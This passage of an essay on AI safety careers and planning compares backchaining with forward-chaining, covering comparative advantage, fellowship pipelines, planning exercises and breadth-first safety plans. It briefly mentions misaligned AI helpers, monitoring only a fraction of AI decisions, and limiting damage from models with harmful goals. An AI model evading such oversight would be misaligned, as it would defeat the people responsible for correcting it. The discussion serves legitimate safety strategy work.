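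If she would add 100 units a year more than the next applicant, the gain is 400 and a 2.5 per cent chance is enough. If she would add only 30 more and the work will matter for just two years, she needs a 50 per cent chance. In a comment on a later version, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, the writer admitted to having thought too little about who else would do the work when planning their own career.

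### Moving towards the decisions

Someone who backchains a career works out which roles the outcome they want depends on, then tries to move towards one of them. Bailey compares these roles using a "bullseye". Suppose the aim is a treaty in which the United States and China agree not to develop superintelligence. The two countries' presidents are at the centre. The next ring contains their closest advisers and the officials in charge of the subject, and the ring after that contains the policy writers those advisers read. Bailey guesses that each ring has 5 to 10 times less impact than the one inside it, so a writer two rings out would have 25 to 100 times less impact than a president.

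Bailey concludes that people can either move inwards, by taking a job closer to the centre or aiming their arguments at someone who is closer, or stay further out and reach many people. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, takes the second approach. Bailey thinks teaching one civil servant achieves fairly little, but BlueDot plans to teach thousands of people a year.

The model leaves out the chance of getting in. Suppose someone has a secure job in one ring and would achieve nothing if they left it and failed to reach the next. If the inner ring has five times the impact, they should try only if their chance of reaching it is above 20 per cent. With ten times the impact, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The model also measures how much influence a person has but not what they would do with it. An adviser who reaches the president's office with nothing specific to propose has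 the same problem as Delcourt, whose plan to "organize behavior change" didn't say which behaviour to change.

A 2026 post on policy careers under imminent superintelligence adds the problem of timing. It suggests that in an ordinary career, a person might earn about 2 "impact points" a year for 30 years or more, so it makes sense to spend the first few years on credentials. But its writer thinks AI may be able to take over AI research completely in around four years, and possibly in one. On that view, most of a person's impact will come from a few short periods when policy can change, which nobody can predict. People therefore have time for only a few large bets over the next one to four years, and a six-year doctorate would take longer than that.

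The post compares this with March 2020, when COVID-19 suddenly made pandemic policy urgent. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The writer therefore recommends doing useful groundwork now, while maintaining contacts and staying free to drop that work when an opportunity comes.

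This reasoning starts from the outcome, but much of the practical advice resembles Perez's. The writer tells people to run many small experiments, reconsider their plans every few months, accept that they may not know where they will end up, and retry ideas that failed in 2024, since the audience has changed. The writer has seen people who knew very little about policy become leading experts on a narrow topic within 12 months. These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how many others tried and failed.

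80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers that do good, gives similar advice in *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026). It recommends building expertise and connections before an issue gets attention, especially in technical areas where officials will have few experts to consult. It warns against working towards a single narrow career goal and against long prerequisites such as PhDs. But its *The US AI policy landscape* tells people early in their careers not to look only at AI policy jobs, because many good entry-level positions have nothing to do with AI. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the first job is quick to get and leaves someone close to an institution that may later make decisions about AI, but they conflict if the job is the start of a slow rise to a senior position.

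### Starting from what a person does well

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote career advice for longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. He suggested choosing an "aptitude", a kind of work that a person can become good at and use in many places, instead of choosing a cause and then a path to a particular role. His examples include running organisations, rising through a government, explaining ideas to a particular audience and doing research on open questions.

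Karnofsky preferred aptitudes partly because people can more easily see whether they are making progress. Whether a suitable job exists in a chosen cause is often a matter of luck, so someone who doesn't get one may learn little about their own ability. But someone who wants to communicate ideas can take almost any job in journalism, whatever the subject, and should know within two or three years whether they are good at it. For independent research, Karnofsky guessed that after about a year of full-time work, or two to three years at a day a week, someone with an excellent fit should have made several new and valid points, and people whose judgement they respect should agree with at least some of them.

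Karnofsky also thought that differences between people within an aptitude probably mattered much more than differences between aptitudes. He therefore suggested that people choose work in which as few others as possible are more in demand than they are, and that they take seriously their own instincts about what to try. He expected that someone who excels at their job and is truly ready to switch will often do more good in the long run than someone who struggles in a job that looks like a top priority.

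This approach still involves reasoning back from a goal, but Karnofsky had done some of that reasoning for his readers by listing only aptitudes that he thought could contribute a lot to longtermist goals. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* quotes his later advice to first gather several options that could each plausibly be the best for impact, and only then choose by personal fit and by how much energy one feels for the work.

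80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* roughly defines fit as a person's chance of excelling in a particular job. The organisation uses fit in its current career reviews in much the way Karnofsky describes. For example, *AI safety advocacy* rates the career "sometimes recommended" because it will be the best option only for people who suit it unusually well. Someone who hates adapting a message to an audience, or who would be unhappy with incremental progress, probably won't enjoy it.

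One reader of Karnofsky's advice took it to mean that they could carry on more or less as normal while developing an aptitude or two. They later decided this was a bad plan, and that alignment would probably remain unsolved if many people followed it. They still somewhat endorsed it as safer advice for a whole community, but worried it would discourage people willing to take bigger risks.

Ngo made a related case in *The career and the community* (2019), arguing that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, which includes skills, credentials, contacts and reputation, and that they could often do this better outside the movement's own organisations. He guessed that new graduates take between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, because they take up their supervisors' time. He thought the same person might plausibly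 be more than ten times as valuable in the same job after some years elsewhere, though he said he was very uncertain about this figure.

Ngo's example was a senior executive at the World Bank, who could influence whole governments. It would be unreasonable to tell a student to stake a career on becoming one. But after a couple of years on that path, the student should have a much better idea of whether it is possible, and can try another field if it isn't. Ngo also warned that many people keep building career capital and never use it for the goals they started with.

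### Which advice needs a long career

Ngo was thinking about what the movement would lack in 10 to 20 years, and his advice depends on having that long. Suppose someone can either start now and do 1 unit of good a year, or prepare for five years, doing no good, and then do 10 units a year. The two choices are equal after *T* years when *T* = 10(*T* − 5), which gives *T* ≈ 5.6. Someone who prepares therefore catches up within a year of finishing, and over 20 years does far more good. But if only four years matter, preparing achieves nothing. If preparation only doubles their yearly output, they catch up ten years after starting to prepare.

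Karnofsky's advice also depends on time, though less uniformly. A two-year test of whether someone can communicate well takes up half of a four-year career, and rising through government usually takes longer than that. A person who already has an aptitude can use it immediately. Short horizons therefore affect people differently according to their career stage. A senior official has already built career capital and has good reason to use it now, while a student may have time for only a few months of preparation. In a post explaining its own change of strategy, 80,000 Hours suggests that readers consider work that would have an impact sooner, given their personal situation and fit.

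Soon after interest in AI became mainstream, Shlegeris, the Redwood Research leader whom Ngo accused of giving up, considered how his own impact would divide between two future periods. He defined a "midgame", in which AI companies don't expect their models to transform the world, and an "endgame", in which they know they are about to build models that will. For planning, he assumed the midgame would last four years and the endgame three. He then asked how much of his career's value would be lost if he died at the end of the midgame.

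If the answer is "very little", he should concentrate on research that AI companies can adopt without further help from him. If it is "most of it", he should use the midgame to become the person those companies will need. For instance, a company might be able to review only one in a thousand of its AI systems' decisions. Someone who had spent four years studying which ones to choose would be extremely useful. Shlegeris had assumed that most of his impact would come in the midgame, but became less sure after thinking about it for a few weeks.

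Shlegeris planned to put about 70 per cent of his effort into succeeding in the midgame, 20 per cent into learning things with no immediate use, and a little into preparing for the endgame. He compared himself to a first-year university student, for whom each month is about 2 per cent of the degree. Such a student shouldn't waste months but doesn't need to sprint through all of them, and Shlegeris thought that feeling rushed had made him less productive the year before. His question is useful even to people who disagree with his dates, because asking it helps them work out which career capital will be ready in time.

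### Ana and Ben

People have to consider what others can do as well as their own personal fit, or what they are good at. *Intro to career choice* (Lizka, 2022) includes Ben West's post "Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at", whose title is a good warning.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between interpretability research and policy work. In a year, Ana can produce 6 units of interpretability or 3 of policy, and Ben can produce 2 units of either. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2 units of interpretability for every unit of policy, while Ben gives up only 1. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in policy.

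This doesn't yet tell them what to do, because they also need to know how much policy is worth. Call the value of one unit of policy *w*, measured in units of interpretability. Ana does 6 units of good in interpretability and 3*w* in policy, so she should switch to policy when *w* is above 2. Ben does 2 in interpretability and 2*w* in policy, so he should switch when *w* is above 1. Their combined output for three values of *w* is:

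| Choice | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1.5 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do interpretability | **8** | 8 | 8 |
| Ana does interpretability, Ben policy | 7 | **9** | 12 |
| Ana does policy, Ben interpretability | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Both do policy | 2.5 | 7.5 | **15** |

When *w* is below 1, both should do interpretability. Between 1 and 2, Ana should do interpretability and Ben should do policy. Above 2, both should do policy. At exactly 1, Ben can do either, and at exactly 2, Ana can do either. Their skills are enough to rule out sending Ana to policy and Ben to interpretability, but choosing among the other three arrangements requires an estimate of *w*.

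Neither can find *w* by looking at their own abilities. They have to work backwards from the goal, perhaps by asking whether a company would use better interpretability tools if no law required it to. At *w* = 3, Ana should leave the field in which she produces twice as much, but someone who follows their strengths probably wouldn't. Someone who reasons only from the goal, however, might conclude at *w* = 1.5 that policy matters more and send both of them there, which would produce 7.5 units instead of 9.

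The table assumes that the outputs of the two kinds of work are added together. If they multiply instead, as the steps in Bailey's stories do, Ana on interpretability and Ben on policy produce 6 × 2 = 12. If they swap fields, they produce only 2 × 3 = 6, and if both choose the same field, they produce nothing. With more people, *w* also changes as they move between fields. If thousands of researchers go into interpretability and hardly anyone goes into policy, one more unit of policy will probably be worth more than before.

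### Where people go and where they are needed

Many newcomers now enter AI safety through fellowships such as MATS and Anthropic's. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how young researchers can get training and funding and publish results without going through the established academic system. This route suits people with short horizons because it takes far less time than a doctorate.

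In August 2025, Chris Clay argued in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* that this system produces too many researchers. He had finished a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully for others. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three, as far as he knew, were for people who didn't want to be researchers. The research fellowships accepted fewer than 5 per cent of applicants, and the other three each accepted 2 per cent or less. He wrote that the fellowships together received more applications each year than there were people working in the field.

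Clay thought the effects continued after the fellowships ended. People who get a place are more likely to stay in AI safety, so organisations that need a manager or an advocate often choose from former researchers, for whom this is probably their second-best kind of work. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding in government and never find out. As evidence of what the field needs, he cited a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism considered leadership, policy expertise and media engagement the most valuable skills to recruit for. But the survey covered effective altruism as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

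A commenter with long experience of hiring disputed part of this argument. Clay had imagined two candidates for a senior management job: a safety researcher who had become a research manager, and a technology manager with an MBA who had moved into AI safety in mid-career. He thought many employers would prefer the researcher because a fellowship looks like proof of commitment. The commenter would also choose the researcher, but because they had already trained researchers to be adequate managers and didn't think they could teach the MBA graduate enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, recalling that they had taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation and all of them had dropped out. If the two of them are right, training as a researcher may be a sensible route to management, and counting the fellowships exaggerates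 the problem.

The acceptance rates also support a different conclusion from Clay's. If non-research fellowships turn away at least 98 per cent of applicants, many people want to do this work but few can get trained for it. Employers may have good reasons not to train them. Another commenter pointed out that a weak research project rarely does much harm beyond wasting a mentor's time, whereas careless operations work, such as payroll or contracts, can seriously damage an organisation. Clay had heard the same from organisations reluctant to take on inexperienced staff.

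A review of hiring needs from spring 2026 projected that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year, compared with perhaps several hundred in policy and governance. MATS reported that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants had gone on to work in AI safety, although it is among the most prestigious programmes and others may do worse. Openings for generalists often attracted hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the employer's requirements. The review found shortages of senior researchers to supervise newcomers and of experienced people to run operations. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board listed information security skills, but very few programmes taught them.

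So the field probably trains too many junior researchers but not too many senior ones. A graduate who takes the advice to follow their aptitude for research may be competing with thousands of similar people, and will add little if the next applicant is nearly as good. An experienced research manager has far fewer substitutes. But people have to be junior researchers before they can be senior ones, and that takes years, which Ngo assumed they would have.

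One alternative is fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field and organising its work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes it as badly neglected because many qualified people prefer direct work, and estimates that an hour of good fieldbuilding can enable many hours of direct work. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, recalls splitting their time between grants for technical safety work and grants for capacity-building, a broader name for fieldbuilding. They moved to capacity-building full-time because the capacity-building team seemed several times more impactful, though they think the gap has since narrowed. The team now has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025.

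The multiplier works only if the people fieldbuilders recruit can do useful work. A programme that doubles the number of junior researchers adds little if nobody can supervise them, and much more if it also finds supervisors. Fieldbuilding provides fairly weak career capital for jobs outside AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours, so it suits people who are confident they want to stay in the field.

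Some organisations have started to respond to the imbalance. By mid-2026 there was a new residency for generalists, and MATS had added a track for fieldbuilders. The evidence is thinnest for policy, where the spring review found almost no public information about which skills organisations were trying to hire for. Ana and Ben would have to ask the people hiring, then decide whether those people are right about what the goal requires.

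## How far ahead anyone can plan

To choose between interpretability and policy, Ana and Ben have to work back from the goal, and the quality of their answer depends on how well they understand the steps in between. Backchainers think people can foresee enough of those steps to choose better work, and forward-chainers doubt it. Computer science has exact results on when a backward search saves effort, but they come from problems that are much better defined than AI safety.

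### What it costs to search from each end

Suppose a goal is six steps away and there are ten options at each step. Someone who starts from the present and tries everything has a million (10⁶) paths to examine. Someone who works back from the goal has just as many if each step could have followed from ten others. Searching from both ends and stopping where the two searches meet takes far less work, because each search covers only three steps. *Solving problems by searching*, a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, puts the total at 2,222 positions, with 1,111 (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) from each end.

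A purely backward search takes less work than a forward one when fewer paths lead into the goal than lead out of the start. If each step has ten possible successors but only two possible predecessors, a backward search over six steps examines 2⁶, or 64, paths, while a forward search examines 10⁶, or a million. For the same reason, a maze with many dead ends and one route to the exit is quicker to solve from the exit.

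People seem to reason in whichever direction has fewer branches. *Why people predict backward or forward* describes six experiments in which participants learned over many trials which emojis tended to follow which, then chose the actions most likely to lead to a rewarded emoji. They reasoned backwards when the sequences branched out towards the future, and forwards when many beginnings led to few endings. But they had practised every transition beforehand, and nobody can practise the steps leading to superintelligence.

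The backward method in these experiments was also biased toward common routes, even when a rarer one had a higher success rate. Suppose 90 people take one course and 9 of them succeed, while 10 people take another and 5 succeed. Most of the 14 successes came through the first course, although the second has five times the success rate. Someone who plans a career by looking at how a field's leaders got there can make the same mistake.

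A backward search needs a goal that the searcher can state and recognise, and knowledge of what leads to each step. A driver planning a route back from the destination, for example, has to know which streets lead to each junction. If the searcher also works forward from the start, the two searches must meet. In the first program that used rules of thumb to search from both ends, which Ira Pohl built around 1970, the searches could miss each other. Later programs fixed this by steering each search towards the other. In AI safety, a theorist who reasons back from superintelligence and an experimenter who works forward from today's models could likewise each make steady progress without their work ever connecting.

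### Chess and the decisive battle

The LessWrong member who opened the 2018 discussion of backchaining thought it worked for concrete projects. A team that wants support for a project needs a presentation, which needs slides, which need figures, so the team should start by getting the figures. They thought backchaining broke down when the goal was distant or there were too many unknowns. In chess, for example, sensible players first build up a general advantage, such as extra pieces or a safer king, and only then plan for a particular ending, such as checkmate with a king and rook on the left-hand edge of the board.

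A commenter answered that the length of the game mattered less than the branching. Chess has an enormous number of possible checkmates, and each can arise from an enormous number of earlier positions, so a player learns little by reasoning back from them. Searching backward may still help with an equally long problem if there are few ways to reach the goal.

The original post's author also offered a military example. Before the Second World War, Japanese naval planners expected a war with the United States to end in one great battle between fleets, as their war with Russia had at Tsushima in 1905. They worked back from that battle to the kinds of ships they should build. They meant their submarines to wear down the American fleet before the battle, so they largely neglected attacks on American supply ships and did too little to protect their own. The United States had started with similar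 ideas, but its losses at Pearl Harbor forced it to advance island by island and build up smaller advantages.

The same commenter tried to reconstruct the Japanese reasoning. Japan wanted to stop Western powers from breaking up its empire. It could persuade them not to intervene, deter them, beat their armies on land, or control the sea so that their armies never arrived. Making such a list is useful even if the planner reasons back no further, and this one is short enough to consider item by item. The commenter thought Japan may even have been right to reason back from a decisive battle, if nothing else gave it a decent chance of winning. Another commenter blamed a failure of imagination, since a planner who listed many ways to lose the war would have thought of the supply ships.

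The doctrine's effect is hard to judge because the United States also had far more industry. Major (2022) calls Japan's preoccupation with decisive battles "problematic", but he also hints in his title, *Ghosts of Tsushima or Kobayashi Maru?*, that no plan would have worked. The *Kobayashi Maru* is a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win. If Japan could not have won either, the failure of its plan is weak evidence about backchaining.

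A third reply was that people can backchain on several timescales at once. The owner of a software company who wants to sell it may decide to release a new version of its product first, which requires fixing a bug, which in turn requires adding a few lines of code to record what goes wrong. Each of these steps is a short backward chain inside a longer one. The owner doesn't plan next year's version in the same detail, because it is too far ahead. Similarly, a chess player can work back from winning to capturing the opponent's queen without knowing what the final position will look like.

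Another commenter asked how anyone knows what counts as an advantage. The original author thought it was usually obvious. In chess it is, because people have finished millions of games and learned which positions tend to win. Nobody has yet made superintelligence safe, so a researcher who wants to build a general advantage has to guess whether better interpretability tools, more money or more friends in government will turn out to be one. The chess objection is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the distant future, but building a general advantage is much harder in AI safety than in chess.

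### Plans for a puzzle game

Arnold, who wants plans to chain in both directions, tried to measure how well people plan when they can't experiment. He used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push words around to change each level's rules. People normally solve it by moving things and seeing what happens. *Exercise*, his instructions for a two- to three-hour session, tells players to look at an unfamiliar level and write out a complete solution before they touch anything, guessing how any new elements might behave. They then give each step a probability, list what might surprise them, revise the plan, and carry it out. If it fails, they can try twice more in the same way before they start experimenting.

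Arnold wanted to help people think about problems where feedback is poor. He worried that newcomers to alignment were choosing interpretability or evaluations because those fields at least have a feedback loop. He didn't know whether practice at a puzzle would carry over to research.

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), he describes running the exercise with three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. Each looked at the level for a while and decided it was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each then gave that assumption about a 70 per cent chance, tried the plan, and failed. They then chose another assumption they would normally have thought unlikely, gave it about 70 per cent too, and failed again. After a third round, all nine predictions had been wrong. Only one researcher had lowered his estimate, to 60 per cent.

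A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. If nine calibrated 70 per cent forecasts were independent, the chance of all nine failing would be 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. These forecasts weren't independent, because each person made three attempts at the same level and may have misunderstood the same thing each time. But even if we count each person only once, the chance of three failures is 0.3³, just under 3 per cent, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

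Arnold thought the researchers had slipped into imagining a more convenient world. A puzzle has a solution, so a player who has ruled out every other answer can conclude that the remaining one is right. The researchers had only run out of ideas, which is much weaker evidence. Arguing that an alignment plan has to work because nothing else will is weaker still, since the alignment problem isn't guaranteed to have a solution.

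Arnold's girlfriend saw similar results with another group of young people, some of whom were 90 per cent sure of plans that failed. A later group, which mixed younger and more experienced people from AI safety, did better. One person solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, made three attempts, gave each about a 50 per cent chance, and got something wrong every time. Three failures in a row at those odds happen one time in eight, so Bob's estimates were reasonable. But Bob was shaken because the errors involved things that none of the predictions had covered. Bob came to doubt long-term planning in general, and was alarmed at how confidently other people talked about events several steps ahead.

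The groups were very small, and several of the experienced people were also pessimists, so it isn't clear whether skill or pessimism helped them. Nobody compared the players' forecasts with forecasts about their own research. Arnold expects that researchers predict much better in a field they know, thanks to years of trial and error and advice from mentors, but he doubts that this skill transfers well to new fields. He got good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the practice helped him little with questions he cared about.

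Planning in the puzzle also differs from planning in research. It is harder because the designers meant the puzzle to be counterintuitive, but easier because the puzzle is small, players know what they have to achieve, and they can see clearly when they have succeeded.

Arnold's results do not support forward-chaining. When he played the game himself, the parts of a level that were easiest to move were often red herrings that gave him more options, but not the ones he needed to win. He often found the solution faster by starting from the end. In other games, he would make steady improvements worth 10 extra units of production or damage, then reach a stage that required 100, for which he would have needed a different strategy from the start. He also worked through a hard physics problem by trying several approaches and checking what he had missed. This felt productive, but he got the wrong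 answer, while his study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got the right one.

People in these exercises were bad at judging both a chain of steps and their own progress. Arnold concludes that theorists, experimenters and people in policy should all be worried. Someone in policy, for example, can see a few things they could change but not whether changing them would affect long-term safety. Arnold is more hopeful about researchers who have worked on several kinds of problem, listed their basic assumptions, and asked themselves what they would do if those assumptions were false.

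### An argument over end-to-end plans

In January 2025, Adam Jones published *AI safety content you could create*, a list of things he wished someone would write. He ran courses at BlueDot Impact and had spent several weeks looking for an end-to-end plan, one that covers every step from today's work to the final goal. He wanted it to address the problems that remain once AI systems do what their developers intend, and to be more specific than "pause" or "regulate companies". He found no clear, well-known plan, and hardly even a plausible story. Many candidates were vague about what to do after preventing misalignment. Others called for a pause without explaining how to achieve one.

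Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician by background, thought that Jones was looking for the wrong thing. His reply, *Alignment is not all you need*, compares the search to a fairy tale about a woman who sees an axe hanging in her cottage and despairs because it might one day fall on a son she hasn't had yet, when she could just take it down. Vaintrob thought people in AI safety were too attached to the idea that they must do everything perfectly or lose. He concluded from the *Baba Is You* exercise that people should avoid having to solve a complex problem in one attempt. He would give up on any future in which researchers learn nothing new before the decisive step, because he thinks success there is basically impossible without superhuman help.

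His main argument is that nobody knows what future systems will look like, how they will go wrong, or which of today's worries will seem silly in retrospect. A complete plan has to rely on what people already understand, so it can tie researchers to their current ideas and cause streetlighting of its own. Wentworth accuses people who follow easy experiments of streetlighting, but the criticism applies equally well to a planner who uses only familiar concepts.

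Vaintrob still values planning on questions where current knowledge should last, such as how AI will interact with governments. He also accepts that some research is too abstract to be useful in any realistic future. For research between these two cases, such as a study of how to measure creativity in models that generate images, he wants people to do good work without first explaining how it saves the world. Bailey would ask for the missing steps between the study and that goal before anyone spent a year on it, and Vaintrob would answer that any steps written today would be made up.

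Arnold agreed that real plans won't be end-to-end and will be messier than an idealist would like. But he thought most researchers planned too little, and wanted them to have a clear story of how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem. He leaves room in his plans to change course, and also expects surprises he hasn't allowed for. He saw the benefit in imagining concretely how the pieces fit, because people who skip this tend to waste time in ways they could have predicted. He also warned against focusing too much on feedback loops, and mentioned a recent note in which Wentworth said he had wasted some time this way.

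Vaintrob replied that the two of them largely agreed. He accepted that all planning involves some backward reasoning, and that people whose work depends on it should worry if they are bad at it. But he disagreed that researchers should therefore practise solving puzzles in one attempt. Children at his school chess club cared a lot about the rule that a player who touches a piece must move it, but strong players in friendly games constantly move pieces around to show each other what might happen. He thought science advances mainly through better ideas and intuitions, and less through holding a long sequence of moves in one's head.

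The remaining disagreement is about how much of the problem allows a second attempt. Vaintrob's approach needs few long chains if developers can test each new system, learn from its failures and correct them. But if one mistake with a superintelligent system is irreversible, somebody has to plan for that system in advance. Someone would also have to work back from the goal of avoiding such a situation, since companies are unlikely to leave room for second attempts unless something makes them.

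A detailed plan can be useful even if nobody follows it, because readers can find its weak points. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on giant data centres wouldn't prevent. Others pointed to passages about slowing that kind of progress, and the discussion turned to whether governments should restrict what researchers publish. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a related draft for AI companies, which also covers which decisions should change if events don't go as expected. This is close to the kind of planning Arnold defends.

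### Several chains at once

As with Bailey's stories, every extra step makes a plan less likely to succeed. A plan with six independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, has only a 26 per cent chance of success. A field can still have fairly good odds even if no single plan does, because three independent plans of this kind have a 60 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.74³).

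How much it gains depends on whether the chains are really separate. If all three rely on some of the same steps, one failure can break them all:

| Steps that the three chains share | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One | 56% |
| Three | 45% |
| All six | 26% |

Spreading out also has a drawback, since people and money that go to one chain aren't available for another. If working on three separate chains lowers the chance of each step from 80 to 70 per cent, the chance that at least one chain succeeds is 31 per cent, only slightly better than concentrating on one. If the chance of each step falls below about 68 per cent, concentrating is better.

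Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, applies this reasoning to AI companies. He calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows one path and fails when any condition along the path turns out to be false. His example is the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which he considered the best from any leading company at the time. He lists eight of the conditions it depends on:

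1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Someone can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities where they exist.
5. The AI systems that help with alignment research are aligned, or people can spot when they aren't, or can use them safely anyway.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
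7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to human survival.
8. An AI that falls short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

If each condition had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold 43 per cent of the time. The true figure may be higher because some of the conditions are positively correlated. For instance, predictable progress makes it more likely that there will be time to work out safeguards. Dickens also notes that the fifth condition is more robust than the others because it can hold in any of three ways.

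Dickens wants "breadth-first" plans, in which one action works under condition A, a second works under condition B even if A is false, and a third works if both are false. Google's plan has a little of this, since its first line of defence is meant to keep a model from having harmful goals and its second is meant to limit the damage if the model has them anyway. Dickens thinks breadth matters most at the first branching, because the first branches carry the most probability. The broadest published plan he knows of covers four futures: an international halt, a single American government project, continued private development with light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. He would like governments to require companies to plan for a list of scenarios, including different speeds of progress.

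Two earlier pieces make similar proposals. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, by Karnofsky, replaces the plan with a set of "plays" that can each help even if people badly neglect the others. In a 2025 piece for BlueDot Impact, Jones listed the main routes to success after spending more than 100 hours reading over 50 plans and interviewing researchers. These routes include international agreements, deterrence by threat of sabotage, careful companies or countries developing advanced AI first, and making society more resilient. He argued that pursuing several routes insures against forecasting errors, and that people often forget this option.

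The list is short enough to go through item by item, as the commenter did with Japan's options. But one route can help or hinder another. Jones thinks a credible threat of sabotage could make countries more willing to sign an agreement, which is plausible. A careful company that races to be first, however, probably makes an agreement to stop harder to reach. Some failures would also defeat every route. A commenter on Dickens's post thought nothing would help if an AI became vastly superhuman without warning within a single 16-hour training run, but considered this unlikely.

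If researchers take different routes and each knows which conditions their own route depends on, none of them has to foresee which route will succeed. This standard is much easier to meet than that of Jones's original search, but harder than Vaintrob's, because someone still has to notice when all the researchers have chosen the same route.

### Keeping score

The record of the forecasters behind Plan A is evidence that some people can see a few years ahead. Astral Codex Ten credits their leader, Kokotajlo, with eerily accurate forecasts for 2021 to 2025, and their AI 2027 scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. A backchainer also has to predict what their own work will change, which is different from predicting how a technology will develop.

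*Have we already lost?* (2026) comes closer to testing a plan. It describes the AI safety community's strategy in mid-2024, as the writer understood it. The plan was to buy time through companies' voluntary commitments to pause if models became dangerous, use that time to get research help from fairly capable AI, and turn that help into technical and political solutions. By April 2026, according to its second part, companies had adopted weaker commitments than the writer had hoped for and AI was advancing fast enough to leave less time, but improvised alignment methods were working rather better than expected. However, the writer reconstructed the plan two years later and gave no probabilities, and a commenter thought it was only one group's plan, so readers can't tell whether the planners had been overconfident or just unlucky.

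Researchers could do better by writing down their predictions before they start. Bailey's tester might predict that an evaluation will be finished by June, that the company will cite it in a decision by December, and that a bad result will delay a release within two years, giving each a probability. Someone else could then score the predictions with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Arnold's three researchers would have scored about 0.48, and Bob 0.25.

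It would take about 50 independent predictions to tell reliably whether someone's 70 per cent forecasts come true 70 per cent of the time or only half the time. One researcher might need years to make that many, but a fellowship with a hundred participants could collect them in one intake. Sorting the results by how far ahead people were predicting would show when their forecasts become no better than guesses. If that happened after six months, Vaintrob would have a strong case against long chains. If forecasts two or three years ahead were still informative, Bailey's exercise would deserve more trust. Comparing projects whose researchers wrote out a chain with similar projects whose researchers didn't would also test Arnold's belief that planning prevents predictable waste even when the plan turns out to be wrong.

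Nobody can score a prediction about the last step, from a safer technique to a safe superintelligence, in time to use the result. Predictions about the earlier steps could be scored now, but turning a research plan into something people could bet on takes work, and Arnold suspects that most researchers never do it.

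## What the record of past research shows

Some AI safety research is old enough to judge by what became of it. Training on human feedback, the sleeper agents study and MIRI's mathematical theory all began with someone asking what safe AI would require, but they turned out very differently.

### MIRI's missing concepts

MIRI (2015) chose research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler. Its example was a program that runs on a computer the size of Jupiter and has the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The program would have to model the world, predict what each plan would do, and pick the plan that leads to the most diamond. With that much computing power, it could try a vast number of world-models and keep those that fit its observations. But the models would be black boxes, so the program couldn't look inside one and find the carbon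 atoms. It would also have to keep recognising diamond after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI concluded that researchers lacked important concepts that they would need no matter how people eventually built advanced AI.

MIRI drew a comparison with computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly. By MIRI's count, Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. The comparison supports working out the theory first, but it also shows how long it can take to put it into practice.

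Even this programme had a forward-chaining filter. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein kept only problems that allowed immediate progress, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that people couldn't safely leave to machines. The programme was also a bet against the most likely route to advanced AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant expects the fastest route to be some messy combination of machine-learning methods, and says that a design built for safety would look very different. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, focused on machine learning, which was to take about half the researchers' time.

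The theorists developed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They also showed how programs that can read each other's code could reliably cooperate. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when every hypothesis one has considered may be false.

It is less clear how such results were supposed to make AI safe. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four different accounts among supporters and critics:

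- The research sheds some light on topics relevant to safety.
- It clears up confusions about agency that would otherwise make alignment hopeless.
- It leads to a theory precise enough to build at least one AI that people understand.
- It leads to a theory that can predict the behaviour of any AI, including one built by methods nobody understands.

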